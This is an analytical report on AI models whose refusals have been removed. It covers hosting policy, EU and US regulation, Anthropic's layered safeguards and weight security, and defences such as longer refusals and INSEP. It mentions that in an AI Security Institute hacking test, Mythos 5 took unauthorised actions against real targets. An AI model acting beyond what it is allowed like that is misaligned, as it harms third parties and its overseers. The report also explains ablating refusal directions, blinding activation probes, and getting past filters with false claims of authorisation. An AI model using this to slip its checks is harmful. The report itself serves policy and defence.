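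PyTorchKR found that the files listed for every entry had the same hashes as the copies on Hugging Face. The catalogue's signature was also valid, but the key for checking it comes from the same site, so it gives a first-time visitor little assurance. Members keep these copies in case the originals disappear. On 1 December, anyone could still download from all 30 original repositories on Hugging Face.

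### Hugging Face's policy and removals

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Whether this covers a model whose refusals have been removed depends largely on how "designed" is interpreted. Removing refusals makes a model more willing to write malicious code, along with everything else it used to refuse, but the person who removed them may have had another purpose. The edited model for criminal courts, for example, was meant to summarise case files without leaving out violent details.

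In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found that other models from the same uploader were still on the site in November, including an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1 and a second edited GLM-5.3. Users have to accept conditions before downloading the second GLM-5.3, which the uploader says refuses only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. The two GLM-5.3 versions differ most clearly in the purpose the uploader gave for them.

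Hugging Face does not apply even this distinction consistently. Several other models on the site were advertised for offensive cybersecurity, and the makers of one said it had produced working ransomware in tests. The company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one such model and left the others.

Hugging Face's content policy would allow it to remove many more models. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, dates the policy to 10 April 2025 in *Hugging Face Content Policy* and had recorded no changes by October 2026. Before uploading anything, users must take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that it could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. This duty may apply only to users in Australia. Where it applies, someone who has just removed a model's safety refusals would struggle to show they had met it.

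Another clause lets Hugging Face moderate content that does not clearly fall into any prohibited category, although ConductAtlas notes that the clause sets out no criteria or procedure. The company can also suspend accounts. Uploaders who disagree with a decision can complain to Hugging Face or go to a certified outside body.

GitHub, which hosts model-editing tools, has a rule based on how software is used. It prohibits direct support for unlawful attacks, such as delivering malicious programs, but allows dual-use material for research into vulnerabilities, malware and exploits. A model host with a similar rule would remove only the edited models it could connect to an attack, leaving nearly all of them online. Hugging Face's rule lets it act earlier, but uploaders can get around it by making their descriptions sound more innocent.

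Hugging Face has had similar trouble with models that make sexual images of real people. After Transformer contacted the company for *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, it removed some, but not all, of the models that broke its rules. A July 2026 letter to the company about deepfake tools, published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), cites a review of nearly 500 Spaces, which are apps that people run on Hugging Face. Only 3 per cent showed any evidence of checking their outputs, and none checked the prompts or images that users supplied. These apps are easier to control than downloaded models because Hugging Face could require filters where the model runs.

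### Selling access to an edited model

On 31 August 2026 a start-up announced a version of GLM-5.3 that it had modified to remove refusals, the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026) reported that week. The start-up presented the model as a tool for offensive cybersecurity, red teaming (testing systems by attacking them) and testing AI agents. According to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026), customers cannot download the edited weights. Instead, the start-up runs the model on its own account and sells access through an API.

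For these customers, an open-weight model has in effect become a closed one. The service increases the number of possible users by making GLM-5.3 available to people who could neither edit it nor afford a machine to run it, but the company can monitor requests, close accounts and withdraw the model. According to 商傳媒, the company's models do not produce text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm, so it has kept some limits. Whether such a service is safer than a download depends mostly on how carefully the seller checks its customers and their requests.

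Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, called the launch a potential "nightmare" and predicted a grey market for companies that want models without their safeguards. Chris McGuire, who studies China and emerging technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, was shocked that American companies could sell dangerous capabilities with no oversight, and that American technology was helping to develop and run these models. His complaint is easier to act on than most objections to open weights, because a company with paying customers and servers is much easier to regulate than an anonymous uploader.

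### Who wants models that answer

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, the developer of a popular tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the edit turns a model into nothing more than "an answering machine". Weidmann regards refusal training as censorship by a handful of large companies and believes that if only the powerful can use unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever.

According to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), Weidmann also says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. This is hard to verify because people run these models privately. NPR found only anecdotes, including accounts of people making pornography and a claim in a pro-ISIS chat room that someone had used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives.

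Security teams have a more concrete reason to want models that don't refuse requests, since they may need to analyze malicious code when investigating an attack. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach it disclosed in July 2026. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) reports that the intruder was an autonomous AI system that carried out tens of thousands of automated actions. The logs were full of exploit code and malicious commands, which safeguards on commercial models are designed to block, as OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* explains. Boudier advises other companies to set up an open model before they need one.

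This is a strong argument for keeping an open-weight model ready, but a weaker one for removing its refusals. Neither account mentions an edit to GLM-5.2, and the official version did not refuse step-by-step exploit development in CAISI's tests. Defenders gain little from an edit if the official model already does what they ask. An edit is more useful where official models refuse, as with the court files. Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, told NPR that police could use an edited model to simulate terrorist attacks.

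Some edited models cheerfully praised users' plans to build a bomb, and Hunter also fears that this could push a lonely person further towards violence. A small model with few skills can do this as well as a large one, so judging models by ability alone, which is reasonable for hacking, would miss this risk.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that unrestricted models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities. But he calls them "a natural magnet for the bad guys" and thinks someone should talk to Hugging Face about distributing them so widely. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks, since publishers lose control of a model once they release it. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, called abliterated models "certainly problematic". CrowdStrike sells protection against attacks,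 so it benefits when companies take such warnings seriously.

Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 work established the scientific basis for these edits, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". Stokel-Walker reports that Arditi would like researchers to look for a middle way, in which users could adapt a model to their needs without removing all its safeguards. Experiments by Joad and colleagues are mildly encouraging, because when they removed a model's safety refusals, many of its other refusals remained. A useful middle way would need finer control than that, for instance letting a court's model describe a stabbing while still declining to help plan one.

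### Whether removing copies helps

Woodward acknowledges that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but distinguishes this from offering ready-made copies to everyone. Ready-made copies help some users more than others. Anyone with a server that can run GLM-5.3 also has the hardware to edit it. Without a ready-made copy, they need some extra time and knowledge, though free tools have reduced how much. Someone who only knows how to download and open a file would face a much bigger obstacle.

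Removing an edited model from a hosting site probably works better against casual misuse than against skilled attackers. Suppose 1,000 people would download the model if it came up in a simple search. When the host removes it, 800 lose interest, 150 find a copy elsewhere and 50 make their own. The removal has reduced the number of users by 80 per cent, but if all the serious attackers are among the 200 who persist, it has not prevented any of their attacks.

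The Civitai case suggests that many people can find another copy of a banned model. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced in May 2025 that it would ban models of real people because of pressure from payment processors. It gave uploaders a short time before the ban took effect. Users organised to archive the models and put them on Hugging Face, where 404 Media later found them, as it reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The advance notice made this easier, as did having another large host that accepted the files. A ban that several hosts enforced at once would probably have worked better.

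People have already started preparing in case hosts take down abliterated language models. Weidmann is working to keep the editing tool available, and PyTorchKR describes a private archive meant to preserve the models themselves.

Hosts would also have to find the models they want to remove. If Hugging Face banned the labels, uploaders could stop using them, and the company would then have to inspect the weights. At the error rates of Hurtado's audit, checking all two million models would wrongly flag about 219,000 harmless ones, far too many for automatic removal.

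Taking down only the models that advertise attacks is easy, but it achieves little if an equivalent model with a more neutral description stays online. Taking down every edited model would make casual misuse less convenient, but it would also hinder people with legitimate uses. Requiring identity checks for the most capable edited models would be a compromise that keeps them available to researchers and discourages some casual users, although any approved user could still share the files.

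### When an editor becomes a provider in the EU

The European Union's AI Act places its main duties for general-purpose models on the provider, normally the company that developed the model. Providers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation.

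The Act sets stricter duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", whether or not the models are open. It presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. These providers must also evaluate and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure.

A person who changes someone else's model can also become a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) limit this to changes that significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator is whether the change takes more than one third of the computation used to train the original. For ordinary models, the modifier's duties then cover only the change.

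To see how far an edit is from this threshold, take a model with 7 billion parameters whose developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²³

One third of that is 2.1 × 10²³. Someone who wants to remove a direction first runs the model on some texts to find it. Reading takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so for 200,000 tokens the total is

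2 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁵) = 2.8 × 10¹⁵

This is 75 million times below the threshold. Changing the weights adds almost no computation, because an efficient program can multiply a matrix by I − rrᵀ in about four operations per weight, or at most 2.8 × 10¹⁰ for the whole model.

Most fine-tuning is also far below the threshold. To reach it, someone would have to train all of this model's weights on another 5 trillion tokens, while Ahmed's Hassaniya texts contained 20.9 million tokens.

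Computation is a poor indicator of what a training-free edit has done to a model, although it is a sensible indicator of how much a model could have learned from extra training. The edit that Fasano and colleagues tested removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals, and edits of this kind need hardly any computation. The Commission could decide that such an edit significantly changes a model's systemic risk, since the one-third rule is only an indicator and the guidelines are not binding. But an editor who reads the guidelines will conclude that the provider's duties do not apply.

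Other EU rules can still apply. A company that offers a chatbot based on an edited model must tell users they are talking to an AI, and additional rules cover high-risk uses such as hiring.

Under the guidelines, a developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository is its provider, and the host is not. However, the Digital Services Act requires hosts to let people report illegal content, and hosts can become liable for that content if they know about it and do not act. A language model without refusals is not illegal in itself, so the act gives hosts little reason to remove one. The act also gives users of online platforms a right to appeal to an outside body, such as the one that hears complaints about Hugging Face's decisions.

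### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report when they release a new model of this kind, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework describing how they assess and limit these risks.

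The 7-billion-parameter model in the example is about 160 times below California's threshold. Even very large open-weight models may not reach it. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters at a time, so by the same formula its developer would have had to train it on

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹) = 1.6 × 10¹⁴

or 160 trillion tokens. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is ten times lower, which corresponds to 16 trillion tokens. A model of this size could therefore count as a systemic risk in Europe and still fall outside SB 53. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, which can add a lot of computation.

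SB 53 counts computation from fine-tuning and other material changes, so it might cover a company that retrained a frontier model on a large scale. It probably doesn't cover a person who edits a model without training, because it defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained such a model or started to. The incidents that must be reported under the law include unauthorised modification of a model's weights that results in death or injury. This could apply to an intruder who tampers with a closed model, but users of an open-weight model usually have permission to change it.

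New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois has a comparable law, SB 315, which will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026).

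These thresholds spare small companies the cost of rules meant for the largest ones. They also exempt a small company that sells access to an edited version of a very capable model, because it has not trained a frontier model and earns far less than $500 million. California and New York also impose no separate duties on hosts of edited models.

### Voluntary checks and bills in Congress

In August 2026, the Trump administration introduced a voluntary framework under which leading developers submit new models to safety checks before release. 商傳媒 reports that the framework does not cover open-source models, and that no federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into any model. The exception for open models is hard to justify on safety grounds, because nobody can recall open weights and a check before release is the last one that can stop them from spreading.

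Open weights are the subject of a wider dispute in Washington. TechRadar's *In a twist of irony* describes how the Hugging Face breach intensified it, because a Chinese open-weight model had helped where leading American models had not. In April 2026, NCITE demonstrated several edited models to House lawmakers. Representative Andy Ogles said afterwards that such software was available on "kind of the black market", though NPR points out that Hugging Face and GitHub are not black markets.

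By early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals for regulating the most advanced models. Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

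| Rule | Developers | Hosts | Modifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Document models; manage serious risks if training exceeded 10²⁵ operations | No provider duties for hosting alone | Provider duties above one third of the original training computation |
| California SB 53 | Reports on new models, incident reports; safety frameworks from the largest | No separate duties | Covered only if they count as frontier developers |
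| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Safety frameworks and incident reports from the largest | No separate duties | Covered only if they count as large frontier developers |
| Voluntary US checks | Optional checks before release, not for open models | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Evaluations; the government could block a model | No main provision | No main provision |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Approval before release | No main provision | No main provision |
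| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Evaluators inside companies; liability for unintended actions | No main provision | No main provision |

Of the three, the MONITOR Act could do the most about edited models, although it is aimed at developers. A regulator that knows how easily people can remove refusals could test an open-weight model with its refusals removed and deny approval if it was too dangerous. The liability in the SAFE AI Act is harder to apply. If someone removes a model's refusals and uses it to break into a company's computers, a court might not hold the original developer responsible, because the user intended the attack. The user would have committed the same crime as with any other hacking tool.

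Any of these laws would be harder to apply to foreign models. The open-weight models that people edit most are often Chinese, and 30 of the 33 entries in the private archive belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. If a US regulator refused to approve such a model, its developer could still publish the weights abroad. Congress would then have to decide whether American hosts may carry them and whether American companies may sell access to them.

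## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: what control of access protects

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. The public got Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards pass some requests to a weaker model. A small group of vetted organisations got Claude Mythos 5, which lacks the cybersecurity safeguards. Both use the same weights. Anthropic enforces the differences in safeguards and access through its own servers and procedures, so customers cannot remove them by editing the model. Someone who stole the weights would escape nearly all of these controls. The value of the arrangement also depends on how soon open-weight models gain the same abilities.

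### One model, two kinds of access

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5's new filters screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and work on building rival frontier models. In Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests and the user sees a notice about the switch. The API blocks flagged requests by default, though developers can have Opus 4.8 answer them instead. Anthropic reported at launch that the filters activated in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

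Anthropic also tested the shared model with its safeguards off. Comparing the scores with Opus 4.8's gives an idea of what the public does not get.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, share of possible flags captured | 78% | 40% |
| Firefox, attempts that produced a working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| CyberGym, known flaws reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are almost equally good at reproducing a flaw that someone has already described, so restricting access to Mythos 5 does little to prevent that. But Mythos 5 is ten times as likely to turn a Firefox crash into a working exploit. The Firefox test left out some of the browser's defences, so both models would probably do worse against the full browser.

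Mythos 5 went first to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders of critical software. A planned programme for biologists would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. Anthropic can therefore choose safeguards for each group of customers without making another version of the weights. Z.ai lost similar control over GLM-5.3 when it published the weights. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept the same division in September, releasing Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners.

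### The layers in order

A request to Fable 5 passes through several layers of protection, and others act after the model has answered. The table shows which layers a change to the weights could weaken.

| Layer | What it does | Could a weight edit affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Decide who may use which version | No |
| First filter | Reads the model's activations for signs of misuse | Yes |
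| Second filter | A separate model judges suspicious conversations | Only through the first filter |
| Refusal training | Makes the model decline some requests itself | Yes |
| Monitoring | Looks for patterns across many requests | No |
| Suspension | Cuts off an account or a whole model | No |
| Updates | Replace filters or the model | No |

The first filter is a probe that reads activations and screens all traffic. It sends anything suspicious to the second filter, a language model with its own weights, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. An edit to Fable 5 can't change the second filter, but it could stop the first from passing anything on. Suppose the probe measures a request along one direction and flags scores above 3. If someone ablated that direction, a harmful request that used to score 5 would score 0, and the probe wouldn't send it to the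 second filter.

An edit aimed only at refusals might leave the probe working. Zhao and colleagues found that a model's internal signal of harm can survive training that makes it accept harmful requests. Only an insider or an intruder could edit the weights on Anthropic's servers, so this is mainly a tampering problem, as with the altered weights in the PoisonGPT case.

On ExploitBench, the filters flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. These runs did not include attempts to evade the filters. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of harmful tasks, and found none. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test before the launch. Anthropic thinks that preventing all such jailbreaks is probably impossible, so it aims to make them slow and expensive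 enough to catch.

The filters also block some harmless work on purpose. In a July post about these safeguards, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Fable 5 should refuse "prohibited" work, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use" work, such as testing a network by breaking into it. It also blocks much of the "low-risk dual use" group as a safety margin. Only "benign" work, such as fixing known flaws, should normally get through. A security team with permission to attack its own network may send the same request as an intruder, and no filter can tell them apart from the text alone. Account checks can show who has permission, which is the best argument for a vetted version.

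Vetted access can still involve many people. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that one life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions from the biology filters on Anthropic's earlier models. Since November 2025, Anthropic has granted exemptions to individual employees of large organisations rather than to whole organisations.

Monitoring detects misuse that no single request reveals. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including that of business customers. A commentary on a security blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic had caught several attacks only by looking across many requests over time. Keeping this data reduces privacy for customers who previously had their data deleted at once, an option that is not available on these models.

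### When a layer fails

Safeguards outside the weights can fail even if no one edits the model. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology filters did not run on the traffic of contractors who rated its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious disclosure in the August report. About 50,000 people had access, and the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. It could run this search only because the conversations had taken place on its own service.

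In April 2026, contractors at outside data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. The key gave them access to several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors could send requests but never reached the weights, so they could no longer use the models once the key stopped working.

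Vetting customers also does little to control the model itself. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, which had internet access and their cyber safeguards turned off. In ten runs, a model took unauthorised action against real targets, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. The institute was the kind of trusted user that restricted access is meant for. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes new rules for outside testers, such as isolating the test environment and monitoring every run in real time.

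### Why customers cannot edit the model

Fable 5 customers send text and images through an API and get text back. The API gives them no access to weights or activations, so a customer who wants fewer refusals cannot edit or steer the model and has to look for wording that gets past the model and its filters. Anthropic can then block that wording for everyone by updating a filter.

A fine-tuning service would give customers indirect influence over the weights. In February, Anthropic was filtering customers' training data for harmful content and automatically testing whether fine-tuning had weakened a model's safeguards. The most capable model it offered for fine-tuning was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. If customers could fine-tune Fable 5, their examples might erode its refusals and shift the activations that the first filter reads, so Anthropic would have to retest that filter for each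 fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning would not affect the account checks or the second filter's weights.

Access to activations would change more, because a customer who could only read them could still learn what input the probe receives from different requests, and one who could also change them could weaken both the probe and the model's refusals. The developer could still monitor the conversations and close the account, so even this customer would have less freedom than someone with a downloaded model.

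Customers can also try to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how the company counters this distillation by hiding some of the text a rival would want to train on. Users see a summary of the model's reasoning, and Haiku 4.5 shortens and paraphrases much of the text that Fable 5 produces between steps of a task. Anthropic tested this by training other models on the resulting transcripts. These models gained less in coding and hacking than models trained on the full text, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic considers the defence "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around it.

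### What stolen weights would undo

Anyone who copied the weights of Fable 5 would also have Mythos 5, because the two models are the same file. The thief could run it without account checks, filters or monitoring, and Anthropic could not suspend or update the copy. Refusal training is the only layer in the table that would come with the file, and the thief could edit it out, as with any open-weight model.

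In February, Anthropic considered two versions of this threat, in which a thief either keeps the model for private use or removes its safeguards and makes it widely available. Anthropic thought the second was unlikely, partly because it expected to notice and act to shut the model down. Shutting it down would be much harder if the thief shared the model files themselves, since every recipient could make more copies.

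The size of the weights gives defenders some help. Anthropic describes its weights as taking up several terabytes and limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The time needed to copy a file is

time = size in bits ÷ bits per second

Sending a 2-terabyte file (1.6 × 10¹³ bits) at 10 billion bits per second would take about 27 minutes. At 10 million bits per second, it would take 18.5 days, during which someone might notice the transfer. These speeds are invented, and a patient thief could still send the file in small amounts or get it out by another route.

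Anthropic also requires a second employee to approve access to weights, uses hardware security keys, and lets only approved devices log in to systems that hold the weights. From April 2026, it reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to these systems and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, partly because Mythos Preview was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers.

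### Which attackers developers can stop

In 2024 the research organisation RAND proposed five security levels for model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The first should stop amateurs, and the second should stop professional hackers who take easy opportunities. The third should also stop criminal groups and insiders. The fourth is meant to stop routine operations by the most capable states, and the fifth is meant to stop their highest-priority operations.

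Anthropic has applied its ASL-3 standard to its most capable models since May 2025. According to the company's February 2026 description, the standard should stop most criminals, activists and corporate spies from stealing weights. It does not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with similar resources, or sophisticated insiders. This falls just short of the third level on RAND's scale, because that level includes insiders.

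The situation had changed little by August. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company says that no frontier developer, itself included, can reliably stop determined states from stealing its models. Outsiders can't verify this for its competitors, but a company has little reason to invent such a weakness in its own defences. Anthropic also expects stealing the model file to become more tempting as stricter customer checks and better protection against distillation make it harder to get the model's abilities through the service.

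In June, Anthropic judged that a determined, well-resourced state would have "a significant chance" of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It did not think states were prioritizing such attempts. The layers around Fable 5 therefore protect much better against ordinary criminals than against intelligence agencies.

### The June order

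Three days after the release, the US government restricted both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) dates the government's letter to 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. The letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationalities, so it cut off access for everyone.

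The Commerce Department sent an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm considers it unprecedented to apply export controls to AI models and to access to them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter. The government did not publish it, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out, so most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic.

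Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards to make it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7, could do the same. If so, the order withdrew a model from hundreds of millions of people over something anyone could still do with a free download. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

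The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the company had also agreed to security commitments, including giving government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards.

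Because Fable 5 is a closed model, Anthropic could withdraw it worldwide, change its protection and bring it back within three weeks. That control also makes customers dependent on decisions they cannot influence. Defenders lost access along with everyone else during those weeks.

### Whether restriction still works

While the order was in force, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that export bans and stricter safeguards on leading models would achieve little. Uren expects that everyone will be able to run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

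Uren's main example is a hacker with modest skills who used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to help break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged only ten requests as violations, and the hacker got past those flags by claiming the work was authorised. Uren thinks an open-weight model could now provide the same help.

This case weakens the argument for closed models, because much of the damage happened before the provider recognised the attack. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* says that OpenAI would probably detect and ban an attacker who used ChatGPT, but monitoring helps only if the provider recognises an attack in time. The case is weaker evidence about Fable 5, which has filters that those older models lacked. If a false claim of permission is enough to get help, that is a reason to verify customers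 before giving them the most dangerous abilities.

Uren's prediction about open-weight models has held up well so far. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview on one exploit test within two months of the article. Evaluators estimate that open-weight models lag by roughly four to seven months in hacking, so restricting a closed model usually delays the spread of its abilities rather than preventing it.

A delay still has value if defenders use it. Suppose a new closed model helps them find 1,000 serious flaws, and software makers fix 100 a month. They would fix 400 before an equally capable open-weight model appears if the lead is four months, and 700 if it is seven. At 20 fixes a month, they would fix only 80 or 140. Faster repairs would then help more than a slightly longer lead. These figures leave out the time it takes to install the fixes.

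Defenders also need access during those months. Project Glasswing covers a limited group, while a small company's security team gets Fable 5, whose filters block some of the work the team needs to do. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, a security researcher worries that restricting the best US models could leave defenders less able to anticipate attacks. Anthropic has widened defenders' access slightly. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 lets users search source code for vulnerabilities, while its safeguards still target the same risky uses as Fable 5's.

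Nobody knows exactly how long the lead is. In June, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, put the US lead over China at six to nine months. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese developers might have much better unreleased models. If so, restrictions on US models would still slow criminals who depend on public models, but not the Chinese state.

Attackers also need time to learn to use a new model. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios in June that much of the AI-generated attack code found in use was not very good, because many hackers lacked the skill to use the models well. That gives defenders some extra time, though probably less as new models need less skilled direction. The case for delay is weaker in one respect for biological weapons, because no software update can remove the danger and preparing medical defences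 can take much longer than a few months.

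## Making open-weight models harder to misuse after editing

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, only protections inside the weights can limit what people do with a modified copy. Researchers have tried making refusals harder to edit out, making safeguards survive further training, and leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data. The last approach has held up best in tests, although it suits biology better than hacking. No defence is strong enough for developers to skip testing modified versions of a model before release, but few report doing these tests.

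### Longer refusals

Directional ablation works because safety refusals depend largely on a single direction. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues suspected that this is partly because refusals are so alike. Most are short and open with a stock phrase such as "I cannot provide", which may concentrate the refusal signal in one place.

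They therefore trained models to refuse at greater length, giving a neutral description of the topic, a clear refusal and a brief ethical reason. When asked how to fake the sender of an email, such a model explains what email spoofing is, declines to help, and describes the harm spoofing does. The training set contained 4,289 harmful requests with refusals of this kind, written by GPT-4o, and 5,711 ordinary requests with helpful answers.

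Abu Shairah and colleagues fine-tuned three small chat models on these examples. They then removed a refusal direction from the original and fine-tuned versions of each model, choosing the direction that reduced refusals most without making the model incoherent. The table shows the share of 550 harmful questions each model refused and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Model | Refused before edit | Refused after edit | MMLU before edit | MMLU after edit |
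|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 100% | 20.7% | 47.5 | 46.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, longer refusals | 100% | 92.7% | 46.4 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, original | 93.1% | 15.1% | 65.6 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, longer refusals | 100% | 90.9% | 65.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, original | 93.8% | 13.6% | 60.9 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, longer refusals | 100% | 96.7% | 59.6 | 54.4 |

The edit lowered refusal rates by 78 to 80 percentage points in the original models but by only 3 to 9 points in the retrained ones. The retraining lowered MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points and made the models 10 to 18 per cent worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity. Editing then did more damage to two of the retrained models than to their originals. Llama lost 4.6 points on MMLU, and 11 per cent of its replies no longer made sense.

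These results are encouraging but narrow. Abu Shairah and colleagues compared their models with the originals, not with models given the same amount of extra training on short refusals, so it is unclear how much the length of the refusals matters. They also removed one direction at a time, while Wollschläger and colleagues found several that control refusal.

### Hiding the refusal direction

A newer defence makes the direction harder to find. Attackers usually estimate it by subtracting a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, trained models at JPMorgan to bring the two groups closer together along that direction. They measure the separation as

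d = (average for harmful − average for harmless)² ÷ (variance for harmful + variance for harmless)

Suppose the averages are 8 and 2 and both variances are 1. Then d is 36 ÷ 2, or 18. If training moves the averages to 5.5 and 4.5 and raises the variances to 2, d falls to 0.25, and an attacker's estimate contains much less of the difference between the groups. Shrinking all the activations would not lower d, because the top and bottom of the fraction would shrink by the same factor.

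The model still has to refuse harmful requests, so the training also rewards it for reproducing its original refusals and helpful answers. Both goals are possible at once because two groups can have the same average and still differ. If harmful requests measured −3 or 3 equally often, and harmless ones −0.5 or 0.5 equally often, both averages would be 0. Subtracting one average from the other would give the attacker nothing to remove, but a later layer could still tell the groups apart by their distance from 0.

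Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six earlier defences on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used five attacks, four of which edit the weights. They also checked whether each model still worked, because a broken model can look safe. One defence reduced the harm score of Gemma-2-2B to 0.007, close to perfect, but only 17 per cent of the model's replies then answered the question. Their overall score accounts for this:

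score = (1 − harm) × lowest quality measure × share of general knowledge kept

The quality measures are the share of replies that are coherent, the share that answer the question, and the share of harmless requests that the model does not refuse. INSEP averaged 0.80 across the eight models, compared with 0.56 for the next best defence and 0.47 for the models without a defence. Each of the six earlier defences did worse than no defence on at least one model.

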